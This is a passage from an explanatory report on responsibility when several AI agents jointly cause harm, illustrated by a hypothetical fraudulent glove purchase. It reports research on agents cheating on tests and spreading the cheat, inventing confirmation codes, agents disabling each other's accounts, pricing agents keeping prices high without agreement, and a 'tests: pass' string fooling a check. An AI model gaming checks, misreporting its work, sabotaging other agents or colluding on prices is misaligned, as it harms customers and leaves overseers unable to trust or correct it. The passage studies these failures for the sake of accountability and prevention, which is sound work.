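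All of these tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not pass, whereas C can usually check a supplier and still make the payment. But an honest agent can also get stuck in real work. Suppose Z's software requires a confirmation code before each payment and the service that issues the codes is down. C can report the fault and leave the hospital waiting, or it can imitate an earlier copy of C that invented a code to get a payment through. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seemed to spread through a swarm of agents, but the agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

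If C learned to skip checks in this way, Z would be the obvious party to blame, because it decided what its agents could read about each other's work and let its software mark a payment as successful just because the money had gone out. The developer of C's model could also have foreseen the problem. Many of Vaid's experiments used only one agent and a prepared file, with no live team. The developer would have seen the effect by adding one file to the test folder, but not by testing with an empty one.

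### Agreeing instead of checking

Agents can also make each other worse by agreeing too easily. Reid and colleagues call it "false consensus" when several agents settle on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. One cause is shared models, as the section on security risks explained. Another is conformity, in which an agent gives up its own answer because the others disagree.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether 12 open models would switch to a wrong answer after being told that seven other participants had all given it. On average, the models switched in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. People conform more, switching in about 32% of trials in comparable experiments.

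However, dissent did not help the models as it had helped people. In the classic human experiments, one person who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A correct dissenter from the majority's group made no clear difference to the models' conformity. If the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter did not, the model switched to the wrong answer in 21.4% of trials, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect, though step-by-step reasoning removed most of it. If three of X's agents approved a supplier and only Y's agent objected, the objection might make A more likely to approve the supplier.

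Agents can become more confident as they become less accurate. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. One agent began with the right answer and 63% confidence. After three rounds in which the group repeated a weak explanation, that agent gave the wrong answer with 80% confidence.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how a whole group gets stuck. They simulated 50 agents that ran the same model and took turns choosing between two opinions after seeing what the others had chosen. They found that an agent chooses the first opinion with probability

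$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

Here $m$ is the first opinion's lead, from −1 if nobody holds it to 1 if everyone does, $\beta$ is the strength of the majority's pull, and $h$ is the model's own leaning. If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group hold the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. The group can then stay with the second opinion for a long time, even though every member leans towards the first.

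With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions could produce this result. It did not happen with renewable energy and fossil fuels, where the group always returned to favouring renewable energy. On another topic, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds, then removed them, and the group kept the opinion those agents had pushed it towards. The agents had no evidence to examine, so the results apply less directly to agents that can look up a supplier in a company register.

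A group may also ignore evidence that one of its members has. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of trials, worse than tossing a coin. Groups running the best model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

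Suppose four of X's agents all know that a supplier has low prices and delivers quickly, but only one knows that its bank account is a day old. They may approve the supplier even though each of them would have rejected it with the full file. A developer who tested one agent with the full file would miss this problem. X could find it by running the four agents together, and could then require each agent to list what it knows before any of them votes. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents give their first answers without seeing the others'. Whoever sets the voting procedure is therefore in a good position to prevent a false consensus, and is harder to excuse if nobody tested the procedure.

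### Misunderstandings between agents

Agents can also fail together because one misunderstands another. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study that attributed about a third of multi-agent system failures to miscoordination between agents. Some agents withheld information or did not ask for clarification, while others acted against their own stated reasoning. The one-third figure is a share of failures, so it does not show how often handovers go wrong.

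Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at the head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the empty airport field would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

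The hospital's loss could have started this way even without a planted instruction. B might report that it has "found" a supplier, and A might take this to mean that B has checked the supplier. A form with a field for who verified the supplier, and how, would have shown that the check was missing, though B could still have entered something false. Testing A and B separately could easily miss the problem, because each does its own job correctly as it understands the word "found". X and Y should have agreed on what a search result means, and either could have discovered the ambiguity by sending a few trial requests.

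Conflicting instructions can cause more damage than vague ones. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote software to shut down each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but with two older models, most runs ended by force or were never settled. None of the three instructions was harmful by itself. Whoever gave all three agents control of the same machine would be mainly at fault, and could have found the conflict by comparing the instructions.

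### When more agents do better

Groups can also improve the result. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266 flaws, while agents searching separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the areas that both searched, the computing effort per flaw was about the same. The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. Missing a flaw did little harm to the group's other work, unlike a mistake in a task where one agent builds on what others have done.

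Adding a checker can help when agents depend on each other. Hu and colleagues had a separate agent review code before delivery. When the programmers could revise their work after a rejection, every reviewer tested reduced the number of cheats that got through. But even the reviewers that caught nearly all the cheats rejected some honest work. Most of them also let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests. Similarly, C might check a supplier more carefully if it did not know that A had approved it.

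A group can also reward bad behaviour through how it assigns work. Hu and colleagues found that several orchestrators gave more work to an agent that cheated than to an honest version of the same agent, because the cheating version's record of passed tests looked better. If X's software ranks payment agents by how quickly they complete orders, A may likewise prefer an agent that skips its checks. This could happen without A cheating, and testing the payment agent alone would not reveal it. X could find the problem by checking whether its ranking rewards speed at the expense of safety.

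### How prices can rise without an agreement

Sometimes agents serve their own principals well but harm others. Suppose two suppliers let agents set the price of gloves, and both agents keep it high without exchanging a message. The hospital pays too much, even though no one has committed fraud and A has made no mistake.

This can happen because cutting prices pays only if the rival is slow to respond. Suppose each supplier earns €50 a day while prices are high and €10 a day while they are low. A supplier that undercuts its rival earns €90 a day until the rival responds. If the rival takes one day to respond, the supplier earns €110 over three days, compared with €150 if it had kept its price high. If the rival's software responds within minutes, the supplier gains almost nothing by undercutting.

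The best evidence from a real market is the petrol-station study from the first section. German stations began to use pricing software widely in 2017, before language-model agents existed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software.

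The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing, such as faster responses to rivals (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four pricing measures changed within four weeks. A station might adopt the software for reasons that would have raised its margins anyway, so they used adoption across the station's brand to separate the software's effect from local conditions.

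The software raised margins by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station used it. Stations in those markets became quicker to match a rival's price cuts but not its increases. Matching cuts faster makes undercutting less profitable, which fits the example of the glove suppliers. Still, Clark and Ershov report no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company involved.

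Language models can reach high prices much faster than the learning algorithms of earlier experiments. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding a price war. The agents could not communicate and did not know that their rival was a machine.

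Prices rose above the competitive level under two sets of instructions, neither of which asked for high prices. They rose further when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. To find out why prices rose, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which suggests that such plans were one cause. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

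Anthropic found something similar with three to eight agents. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list when they didn't.

Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that prices were 22% above the competitive level when two similar agents competed, but only 10% above it when one agent was less patient and 7% when the agents had different data. Adding competitors also broke up the coordination. But Fish and colleagues found that their results held when firms used different kinds of pricing agents. It therefore remains uncertain how common high prices will be in real markets.

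The way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two setups. In one, agents saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. In the other, agents saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their strategy less often. Agents that saw rivals' prices could keep prices high when they competed with each other, while agents that saw only the summaries moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

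A seller could not have discovered the problem by testing its agent alone. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it performed best at setting prices for a firm with no competitors, and that test did not show what two such agents would do together. But a seller can easily run its agent against a copy, and these experiments are a good reason to do so. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

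Sellers cannot test their agents against rivals whose settings are secret, and sharing those settings could make it easier to coordinate prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it. An authority could obtain several sellers' agents and run them together, which an honest seller could not easily do alone. A later section covers the law on harm that companies' agents cause together.

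### Who could test the whole group?

Reid and colleagues advise companies to test agents together, over many rounds and in the arrangement the companies will use. The test should begin with a few agents that can take only a few kinds of action. Testers should also introduce faults on purpose, such as a delayed reply or a corrupted result. If the hospital ran A, B and C itself, it could do all of this, so it would have little excuse for testing them only one at a time.

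If three companies run the agents, each must provide its agent for the test and report any later change to it. A marketplace could require this before admitting an agent. The number of agents matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can strengthen, create or override a model's biases, and that the result does not change steadily as a group grows. A test of four agents may therefore fail to predict how forty will behave.

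If A picks its partners from a public directory during the purchase, nobody can assemble the exact chain in advance. But X can test A with stand-ins for those partners, such as a search agent that returns an unchecked record or four advisers that all recommend the same fraudulent supplier. Such tests need no help from Y or Z, and they would probably have shown that A places orders without checking B's answer. X could therefore have foreseen its own part in the hospital's loss.

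Stand-ins are less useful when the harm depends on many live agents responding to each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a limited computer system each kept requesting to run jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that makes requests this often may cause no trouble when it has the system to itself. The system's operator is better placed than any single developer to foresee the overload, and could prevent it by limiting how often each agent can make requests.

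## Can investigators find which agent caused a failure?

Testing agents together would prevent only some losses. After the hospital loses its €50,000, investigators have to work out whose mistake caused the loss, and how much they can find out depends on what X, Y and Z recorded at the time.

### What a log has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent began the task. This happens easily because ordinary logging software usually sits next to the tool. It can identify the account that made the call, but the request behind the call came earlier, perhaps from another company. In the hospital case, the bank's record would show a payment from Z's account and Z's log would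 show that C made it, but neither would necessarily identify A or the hospital.

To show who requested a task, each company has to record a handover both when its agent passes a task on and when its agent receives one. For A's order to C, the entries should contain a reference number for the whole purchase, the sender and recipient, the credential that proves the hospital's permission, the exact content of the order and the time.

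*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller format to study failures. For every step, the format records which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and the raw results of any tools it used. It also records each agent's role, instructions and tools. The inputs matter because if Z kept only C's output, "payment sent", nobody could tell whether A had told C that the supplier was verified.

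Logs should also record failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. A log with only the final email would omit the first attempt. Similarly, if C had refused the payment and A had reworded the order until C accepted it, an investigator would judge A much more harshly.

An omitted check is harder to record because there is no event to log. If A's log has no entry for a supplier check, A may have skipped the check, or X's software may not record checks at all. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information that no entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether an agent followed the rule. X could avoid this problem by having its software log, for every order, either the result of the check or that A made none.

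### Measuring a broken chain

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record shows who was behind each action. Both use the chain from the agent that acted back to the principal who began the task. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties an auditor can identify per action, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first missing link.

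The hospital's purchase involves three relevant actions. The table shows how many parties an auditor could identify for each action, first with full records and then with one link missing.

| Action | Full chain | Nothing missing | Z did not record that A asked C | X did not record that the hospital asked A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's search | B, A, hospital | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A's order | A, hospital | 2 | 2 | 1 |
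| C's payment | C, A, hospital | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution completeness | | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 0/3 = 0 |
| Attribution chain depth | | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | 6/3 = 2 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |

A single missing link near the top breaks all three chains, while one between A and C breaks only the chain for the payment, the action the hospital cares about most. In the second case completeness is still 0.67, even though an auditor could not connect the €50,000 to anyone but C. The measure gives a search and a payment equal weight, and Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good enough.

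Even a perfect score would leave out B's role. B supplied the false record that A relied on, but it does not appear in the chain for the payment because it never asked anyone to pay. A list of who delegated to whom would explain why C paid, but not why it paid this supplier. Nian and colleagues recognise that when several agents produce an outcome together, an auditor needs a map of whose output influenced whose action.

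### Protecting the logs and putting them together

After a loss, a company may be tempted to edit its log. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the software can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, a short code calculated from that entry's contents, so changing one entry breaks the match with those after it. At level 3, the entries also carry digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without trusting the company's system.

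Signing a log later does not help much, because somebody may already have changed it. Nor would B's signature make its false record true.

Protecting records well adds too little delay to justify weak protection. Software by some of the same researchers checks each tool call before it happens and writes a signed record. This typically adds 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes seconds to respond. However, the software identifies the agent that acted more reliably than it records the chain of requests behind the action. Another format, by Ojewale and colleagues, protects its entries with hashes but covers the life of a model, from training to deployment. It could show which model version agent B was running, but not why agent A accepted B's answer.

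Nian and colleagues also propose an "Auditability Card", on which a developer answers six questions about what its system records, how well it protects the record and what happens if logs go missing. X could ask Y for such a card before letting A use B.

The hospital would still face three separate logs. X has A's, Y has B's and Z has C's, and each company may have reasons not to share, such as trade secrets or patients' data in the logs. Privacy law can also require companies to keep less data than an auditor would like. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of how several companies could reach a joint finding without any of them holding the complete record. Signed handovers would help with part of this problem. If A signs what it sends and C signs what it receives, a difference between the two shows that something changed on the way. The signed record that Laws and colleagues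 built serves a similar purpose.

If the logs are lost, investigators may still be able to use the text itself to work out which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method in which each agent's model favours certain words in a pattern tied to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent's identity, accuracy by agent was only 22% to 24%, though the alternatives reached at most about 4%. The companies would have to set this up beforehand, and it would identify the agent that wrote a message, not the one that requested it.

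### Finding the culprit automatically

Agent logs can be very long, and reading one failed run can take a person tens of minutes. Researchers therefore try to automate failure attribution, the task of identifying which agent caused a multi-agent system to fail, and at which step. This work started with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 184 failed runs, and that experts marked one step in each as the cause. A method gets the log and has to name the same agent and step, so its accuracy score measures agreement with the experts. Language models did little better than chance at finding the step.

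One reason is that the logs in Who&When contain what the agents produced but not what they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with full records of 220 failures. They also kept the software that produced each run, which makes it possible to rerun the system from a suspicious step.

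*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a very small model on thousands of labelled failures to estimate how likely each agent and each step was to be at fault. The table gives the main results from both studies.

| Failures | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | Language model, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Language model, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
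| TraceElephant | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | Small trained model | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When | Small trained model | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the small model's estimates | 67.4% | 43.5% |

Better records improved Chen and colleagues' results more than reruns did. Their figures somewhat overstate how accurate the method would be in practice, because it was given the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. Without that answer, accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Someone investigating the hospital's loss would know that the supplier was fake, but in many failures nobody knows yet what the right result would have been.

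The small model did best on TracerTraj, the collection it had trained on, and much worse on failures from elsewhere. That drop matters for a chain like the hospital's, which nobody has seen fail before. Combining the small model with a large one worked considerably better than using either alone, but still identified the wrong step more often than the right one.

Newer general models have not solved the problem by themselves. *ReCast* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the logs one step at a time, found the step that caused the failure in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the part of Who&When or TraceElephant.

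Attribution is easier when the question is coarser and the investigator can test its answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that examines failures in software tasks by running code and reading error messages. Its best version agreed with human judgements almost as well as humans agreed with each other, with scores of 0.833 and 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to defects in the task, so a company that used one to investigate its own agent would get results biased in the agent's favour.

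Some failures are hard to find because no single step looks wrong. The misunderstanding over the word "found" in the previous section would leave no obvious error in either agent's log. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model to check first whether a certain type of error occurred anywhere in the run, and then which agents were responsible. The method can name more than one agent, so it suits the hospital case better than a benchmark with a single correct answer does.

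### Can the agents investigate themselves?

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents that performed a task decide which agent caused its failure. Each agent reviews its own conduct and the others', then votes in private. With one DeepSeek model, the full method identified the responsible agent in 57.9% of 121 cases from Who&When, compared with 30.6% when a single copy of that model read the whole log.

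The comparison makes the method look better than it is. The cases involved two to four agents, so picking one at random would have been right about 36% of the time, and the single evaluator did worse. The researchers also supplied the number of agents at fault, so the method always named the correct number, whereas the single evaluator sometimes reported no fault. The stronger DeepSeek model in the table above reached 58.7% on the whole benchmark without a vote.

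In a simulated trading firm with 12 agents, the agents' votes identified the culprit about 85% of the time when each agent had seen only its own assessment, but only about 36% of the time when the agents read each other's assessments before voting. Most of the agents mentioned an odd but harmless error in one data feed. After reading about the error, many of them added the analyst who used that feed to their list of suspects, and the analyst got as many votes as the real culprit. Letting the agents question each other raised accuracy only to 67%. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that agents should assess themselves and vote without discussing the case.

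Faults were harder to trace in a simulated rehabilitation clinic. When the researchers planted several faults in one session, the full method found the exact combination in at most 29% of trials. The single evaluator also had trouble with errors that began early. In 60 trials per model, the agent that made the first diagnosis was at fault, alone or with others. The evaluator was right in at most two of these trials with any model, and typically blamed a later agent or none. With the agents' votes, each model was right in 15. In the hospital's purchase, B resembles the diagnosing agent because it made the first mistake and the others built on it.

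The agents in these tests had nothing to gain from blaming each other. In a vote among A, B and C, however, X, Y and Z would each save money if the vote went against another company's agent. The method gives extra weight to an agent that accuses itself, which is sensible if agents are candid but useless if their owners have told them never to accuse themselves.

### Whose mistake was decisive?

In up to about 60% of cases, the three experts who annotated 289 failures for In and colleagues disagreed about which steps had caused the failure. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code, so they located the mistake in different places. In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with one official answer mark reasonable answers as wrong and make language models look worse than they are. When the researchers asked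 the models several times, the range of answers matched the range of expert opinion fairly well.

Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely, scoring 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then settled the doubtful cases together. The agreement may have been higher partly because the two studies used different cases. Another likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had a rule for what counts as a mistake, while In and colleagues deliberately didn't tell their experts what counts as one.

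Their rule selects the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a verifier two steps later is supposed to catch such errors but misses it. The rule assigns the failure to the verifier, because the system could have recovered until then. In the hospital case, the decisive step is C's payment, because C was supposed to check the supplier and the money was safe until C paid. B's false record and A's omitted check are not decisive, because C could still have prevented the loss after both. A rule that selected the first visible mistake would identify B instead.

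The rule is partly causal, as the word "inevitable" suggests, because C's payment made the loss final. But it is also partly normative, because it depends on what each agent had a duty to do. Suppose Z had never undertaken that C would check suppliers, and C's only job was to pay the orders it received. Even if the agents exchanged the same messages and sent the same money to the same account, the rule would now blame A, because no later agent had the job of correcting A's mistake.

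The same is true of its idea of recovery. If C skipped its check every time, the loss was already certain when A placed the order. Calling the purchase recoverable at that point requires assuming that C would do what it was supposed to do.

This kind of rule makes sense for an engineer who wants to know which safeguard to repair, but it is less suitable for dividing blame between companies. A and C both skipped a check, yet C gets all of the blame. The rule also gives Z a reason to state in its terms that C does not check suppliers. Z would then escape blame for the next fraud, and the hospital would be less well protected.

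Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by repeating a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting an error, so the researchers know where the failure started. But a run with one inserted error has a simpler history than a purchase in which three agents made errors.

### Dividing a loss among several agents

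When several mistakes cause a loss together, testing them one at a time gives misleading answers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step alone prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible. But if an investigator tests each step with the other already corrected, the failure never occurs, so neither step seems to matter.

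The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this by considering every order in which the mistakes could enter. To apply it to the hospital case, imagine a purchase in which A, B and C all behave correctly. Then switch them, one at a time, to what they actually did. Each agent is charged with the change in the probability of a loss when its turn comes, and its share is the average of these charges over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the probability of a loss when only the agents in the group $S$ make their mistakes, the share of agent $i$ among $n$ agents is

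$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all agents, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

If either check would have exposed the fraud and stopped the payment, the loss requires all three mistakes, so the last agent to switch always changes the outcome. Suppose instead that the hospital's software blocks an order only if both A and C report a problem, so that one false alarm cannot hold up supplies. Then B's false record and one omitted check are enough to cause a loss. The table shows which agent changes the outcome in each of the six sequences in which the agents can switch.

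| Order of switching | If either check would have stopped the loss | If both checks were needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | B |
| A, C, B | B | B |
| B, A, C | C | A |
| B, C, A | A | C |
| C, A, B | B | B |
| C, B, A | A | B |
| Shares | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | A 1/6, B 2/3, C 1/6 |

B's share doubles from one column to the other, although each agent did the same thing in both. The columns differ in what would have happened if A or C had checked, and investigators cannot determine that from the log of the actual purchase.

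The shares change under other assumptions. If C's check would only have consulted the fraudster's own web page, it would have been useless, so C's share would be zero and A and B would each get half. Or suppose that A's check catches 60% of such frauds and C's catches 90%, independently of each other, and that either check can stop the payment. The shares are then 21% for A, 43% for B and 36% for C. C gets more than A because it skipped the more effective check. If these shares determined who pays, they might discourage Z from designing good checks.

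Investigators can estimate what would have happened by running the system again with some of the mistakes corrected. Three agents give only eight combinations, but the number doubles with each added agent, and each combination needs several runs because a model can respond differently each time. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier experiments with such methods stopped at about 1,000 agents. *Causal Agent Replay* reduces the work by randomly sampling the orders in which mistakes are corrected. The hospital's investigators would also need the cooperation of X, Y and Z, and a copy of a web page that the fraudster has probably taken down.

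A rerun can also differ from the original run. If B had returned a genuine supplier, A might have ordered a different quantity at a different price. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calculates shares from a single log, by tracing which agent supplied or reworked each piece of information in the final result. In a medical test with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than trying every combination and ranked the agents' contributions similarly. But A and C contributed to the hospital's loss by failing to check, and a missing check leaves no information to trace. The paper also found agents that contributed little to the result but could do a lot of damage when they failed.

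### Why a causal share is not yet responsibility

These calculations leave out the fraudster. If either check would have stopped the loss, the fraudster's page was as necessary to it as each of the three mistakes, so adding the fraudster as a fourth party would give each party a quarter of the blame. But few people would say that a person who planned the theft is only a quarter to blame for it, or no more to blame than an agent they deceived.

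The calculation leaves out what each party knew and how easily it could have done better. B's share might be two thirds even though Y had built the most careful search agent on the market. C's share might be one sixth even though a manager at Z had switched off its checks to speed up payments. Most people would blame the manager more than anyone at Y.

The shares also have to add up to the whole loss. This is reasonable for dividing a bill but may not be for assigning blame, as the earlier example of two people who shoot a third at the same moment suggests. The calculation also starts from a purchase in which every agent behaves correctly. Like the rule that blames the last checker, it therefore depends on somebody first deciding what the agents' duties were, in this case that A and C should have checked.

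Finally, A's share of the responsibility must still be divided among people and companies. X chose A's settings, another company may have built its model, and the hospital decided how much A could spend. A later section describes the rules courts use to divide compensation among them. A Shapley value could be evidence of how much each agent's mistake mattered, but a court would also want to know who at X had seen A skip its checks before, when they found out, and who decided to keep A running. Even a perfect log of the agents' messages would not contain those facts, which would be in the companies' emails and meeting notes.

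## Can human supervisors answer for what many agents do?

An investigator would find those facts more easily if X had put one named person in charge of A before the purchase. Guidance for managers now often recommends this. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 29 experts by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, in which 72% agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The organisers then advised companies to name a human accountable for every decision.

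Companies can make a person accountable for an agent by naming an owner who answers for everything it does, or by having someone approve each important action before the agent carries it out. An owner can do the job without seeing most of the agent's actions, but an approver has to look at each important one.

### The case for a named person

The hospital can get an apology and a refund from X but not from A, and it is more likely to get them if someone at X cannot pass the complaint to a colleague. An owner who knows in January that she will have to answer for A in June also has a reason to test it before then. Reid and colleagues compare this responsibility with the way leaders answer for their teams.

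Another advantage of approval is that a person may notice something no rule covers. An experienced buyer might wonder why an unknown company has so many gloves in stock. If the buyer can refuse the payment, there is also someone who could have prevented the loss.

If no one is named as an agent's owner, the terms of service may decide who is responsible. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined such terms and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, making the user responsible for the output however much the agent did alone. An owner who agreed to the role in advance is in a better position than an employee who typed one request and learns of these terms after the money is lost.

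### When there is too much to review

Suppose Z runs 20 payment agents that each take 30 consequential actions an hour, or 600 in total. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each action can examine 30 an hour, or 5%. If every action has to wait for approval, 4,560 will be waiting after an eight-hour day, which is another 19 working days of review. To keep up, the reviewer would have to approve one every six seconds.

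Even two minutes may be too short for a proper check. If the check means looking up the supplier in the company register and phoning it, and this takes ten minutes, one reviewer can check only 1% of the actions.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, distinguish between authority and capacity. A person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises them as the one who does. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong well enough to answer for it. The paper defines a responsibility vacuum as a case where a person or system has taken an irreversible action and nobody had both authority and capacity.

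Romanchuk and Bondar's main example is software development, where agents write changes to a program, automatic tests check the changes and a person approves them. Let $G$ be the number of decisions per hour that need approval and $H$ the number a person can properly verify. If $G$ is no larger than $H$, the reviewer can understand each change. Once $G/H$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$, they argue, the reviewer stops examining changes and approves whatever has passed the tests. At Z, $G/H$ is 20. The approval log looks the same whether or not the reviewer examined the changes, because it records that the reviewer clicked "approve" and not what the reviewer read.

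The automatic signals may also be less reliable than they appear. In one of their illustrations, a program accepts an agent's work if the text contains the words "tests: pass", even if nobody ran the tests. A message from A that contains "supplier: verified" could get past Z's software in the same way.

After a failure, the reviewer can point to the tests, which passed because of what the agent reported. Everyone followed the procedure, but the investigator finds no one who both authorised the change and understood it.

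### Can more checks make this worse?

Companies often add more automatic checks after a failure. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can widen the gap between what reviewers approve and what they understand. Reading ten green ticks is quicker than reading the order, so a reviewer short of time will read the ticks instead. Over time the company comes to expect this pace, and reviewers lose the habit of opening the original documents.

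The paper presents a model with schematic examples but no data, and it does not estimate $\tau$ for any workplace. Romanchuk and Bondar assert that review breaks down abruptly at the threshold, but it might just as well worsen gradually. A reviewer at Z could read 30 orders properly and approve the other 570 without checking them, or read the largest payments and skim the rest.

Their claim about checks is plausible, but it is about accountability, not safety. Suppose 1% of Z's 600 actions an hour are harmful, which is six an hour. A reviewer who examines a random 5% of actions, and catches every harmful one among them, lets through an average of 5.7 an hour. Now suppose Z adds a check that blocks 90% of harmful actions, and the reviewer responds by no longer reading any. Only 0.6 an hour get through. The hospital is much safer than before, although nobody at Z understands the payments that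 still go wrong. Z should keep the check, but it should not treat the reviewer's click as an additional safeguard.

### The moral crumple zone

Even if nobody can answer for a failure, somebody may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

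Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Yet managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

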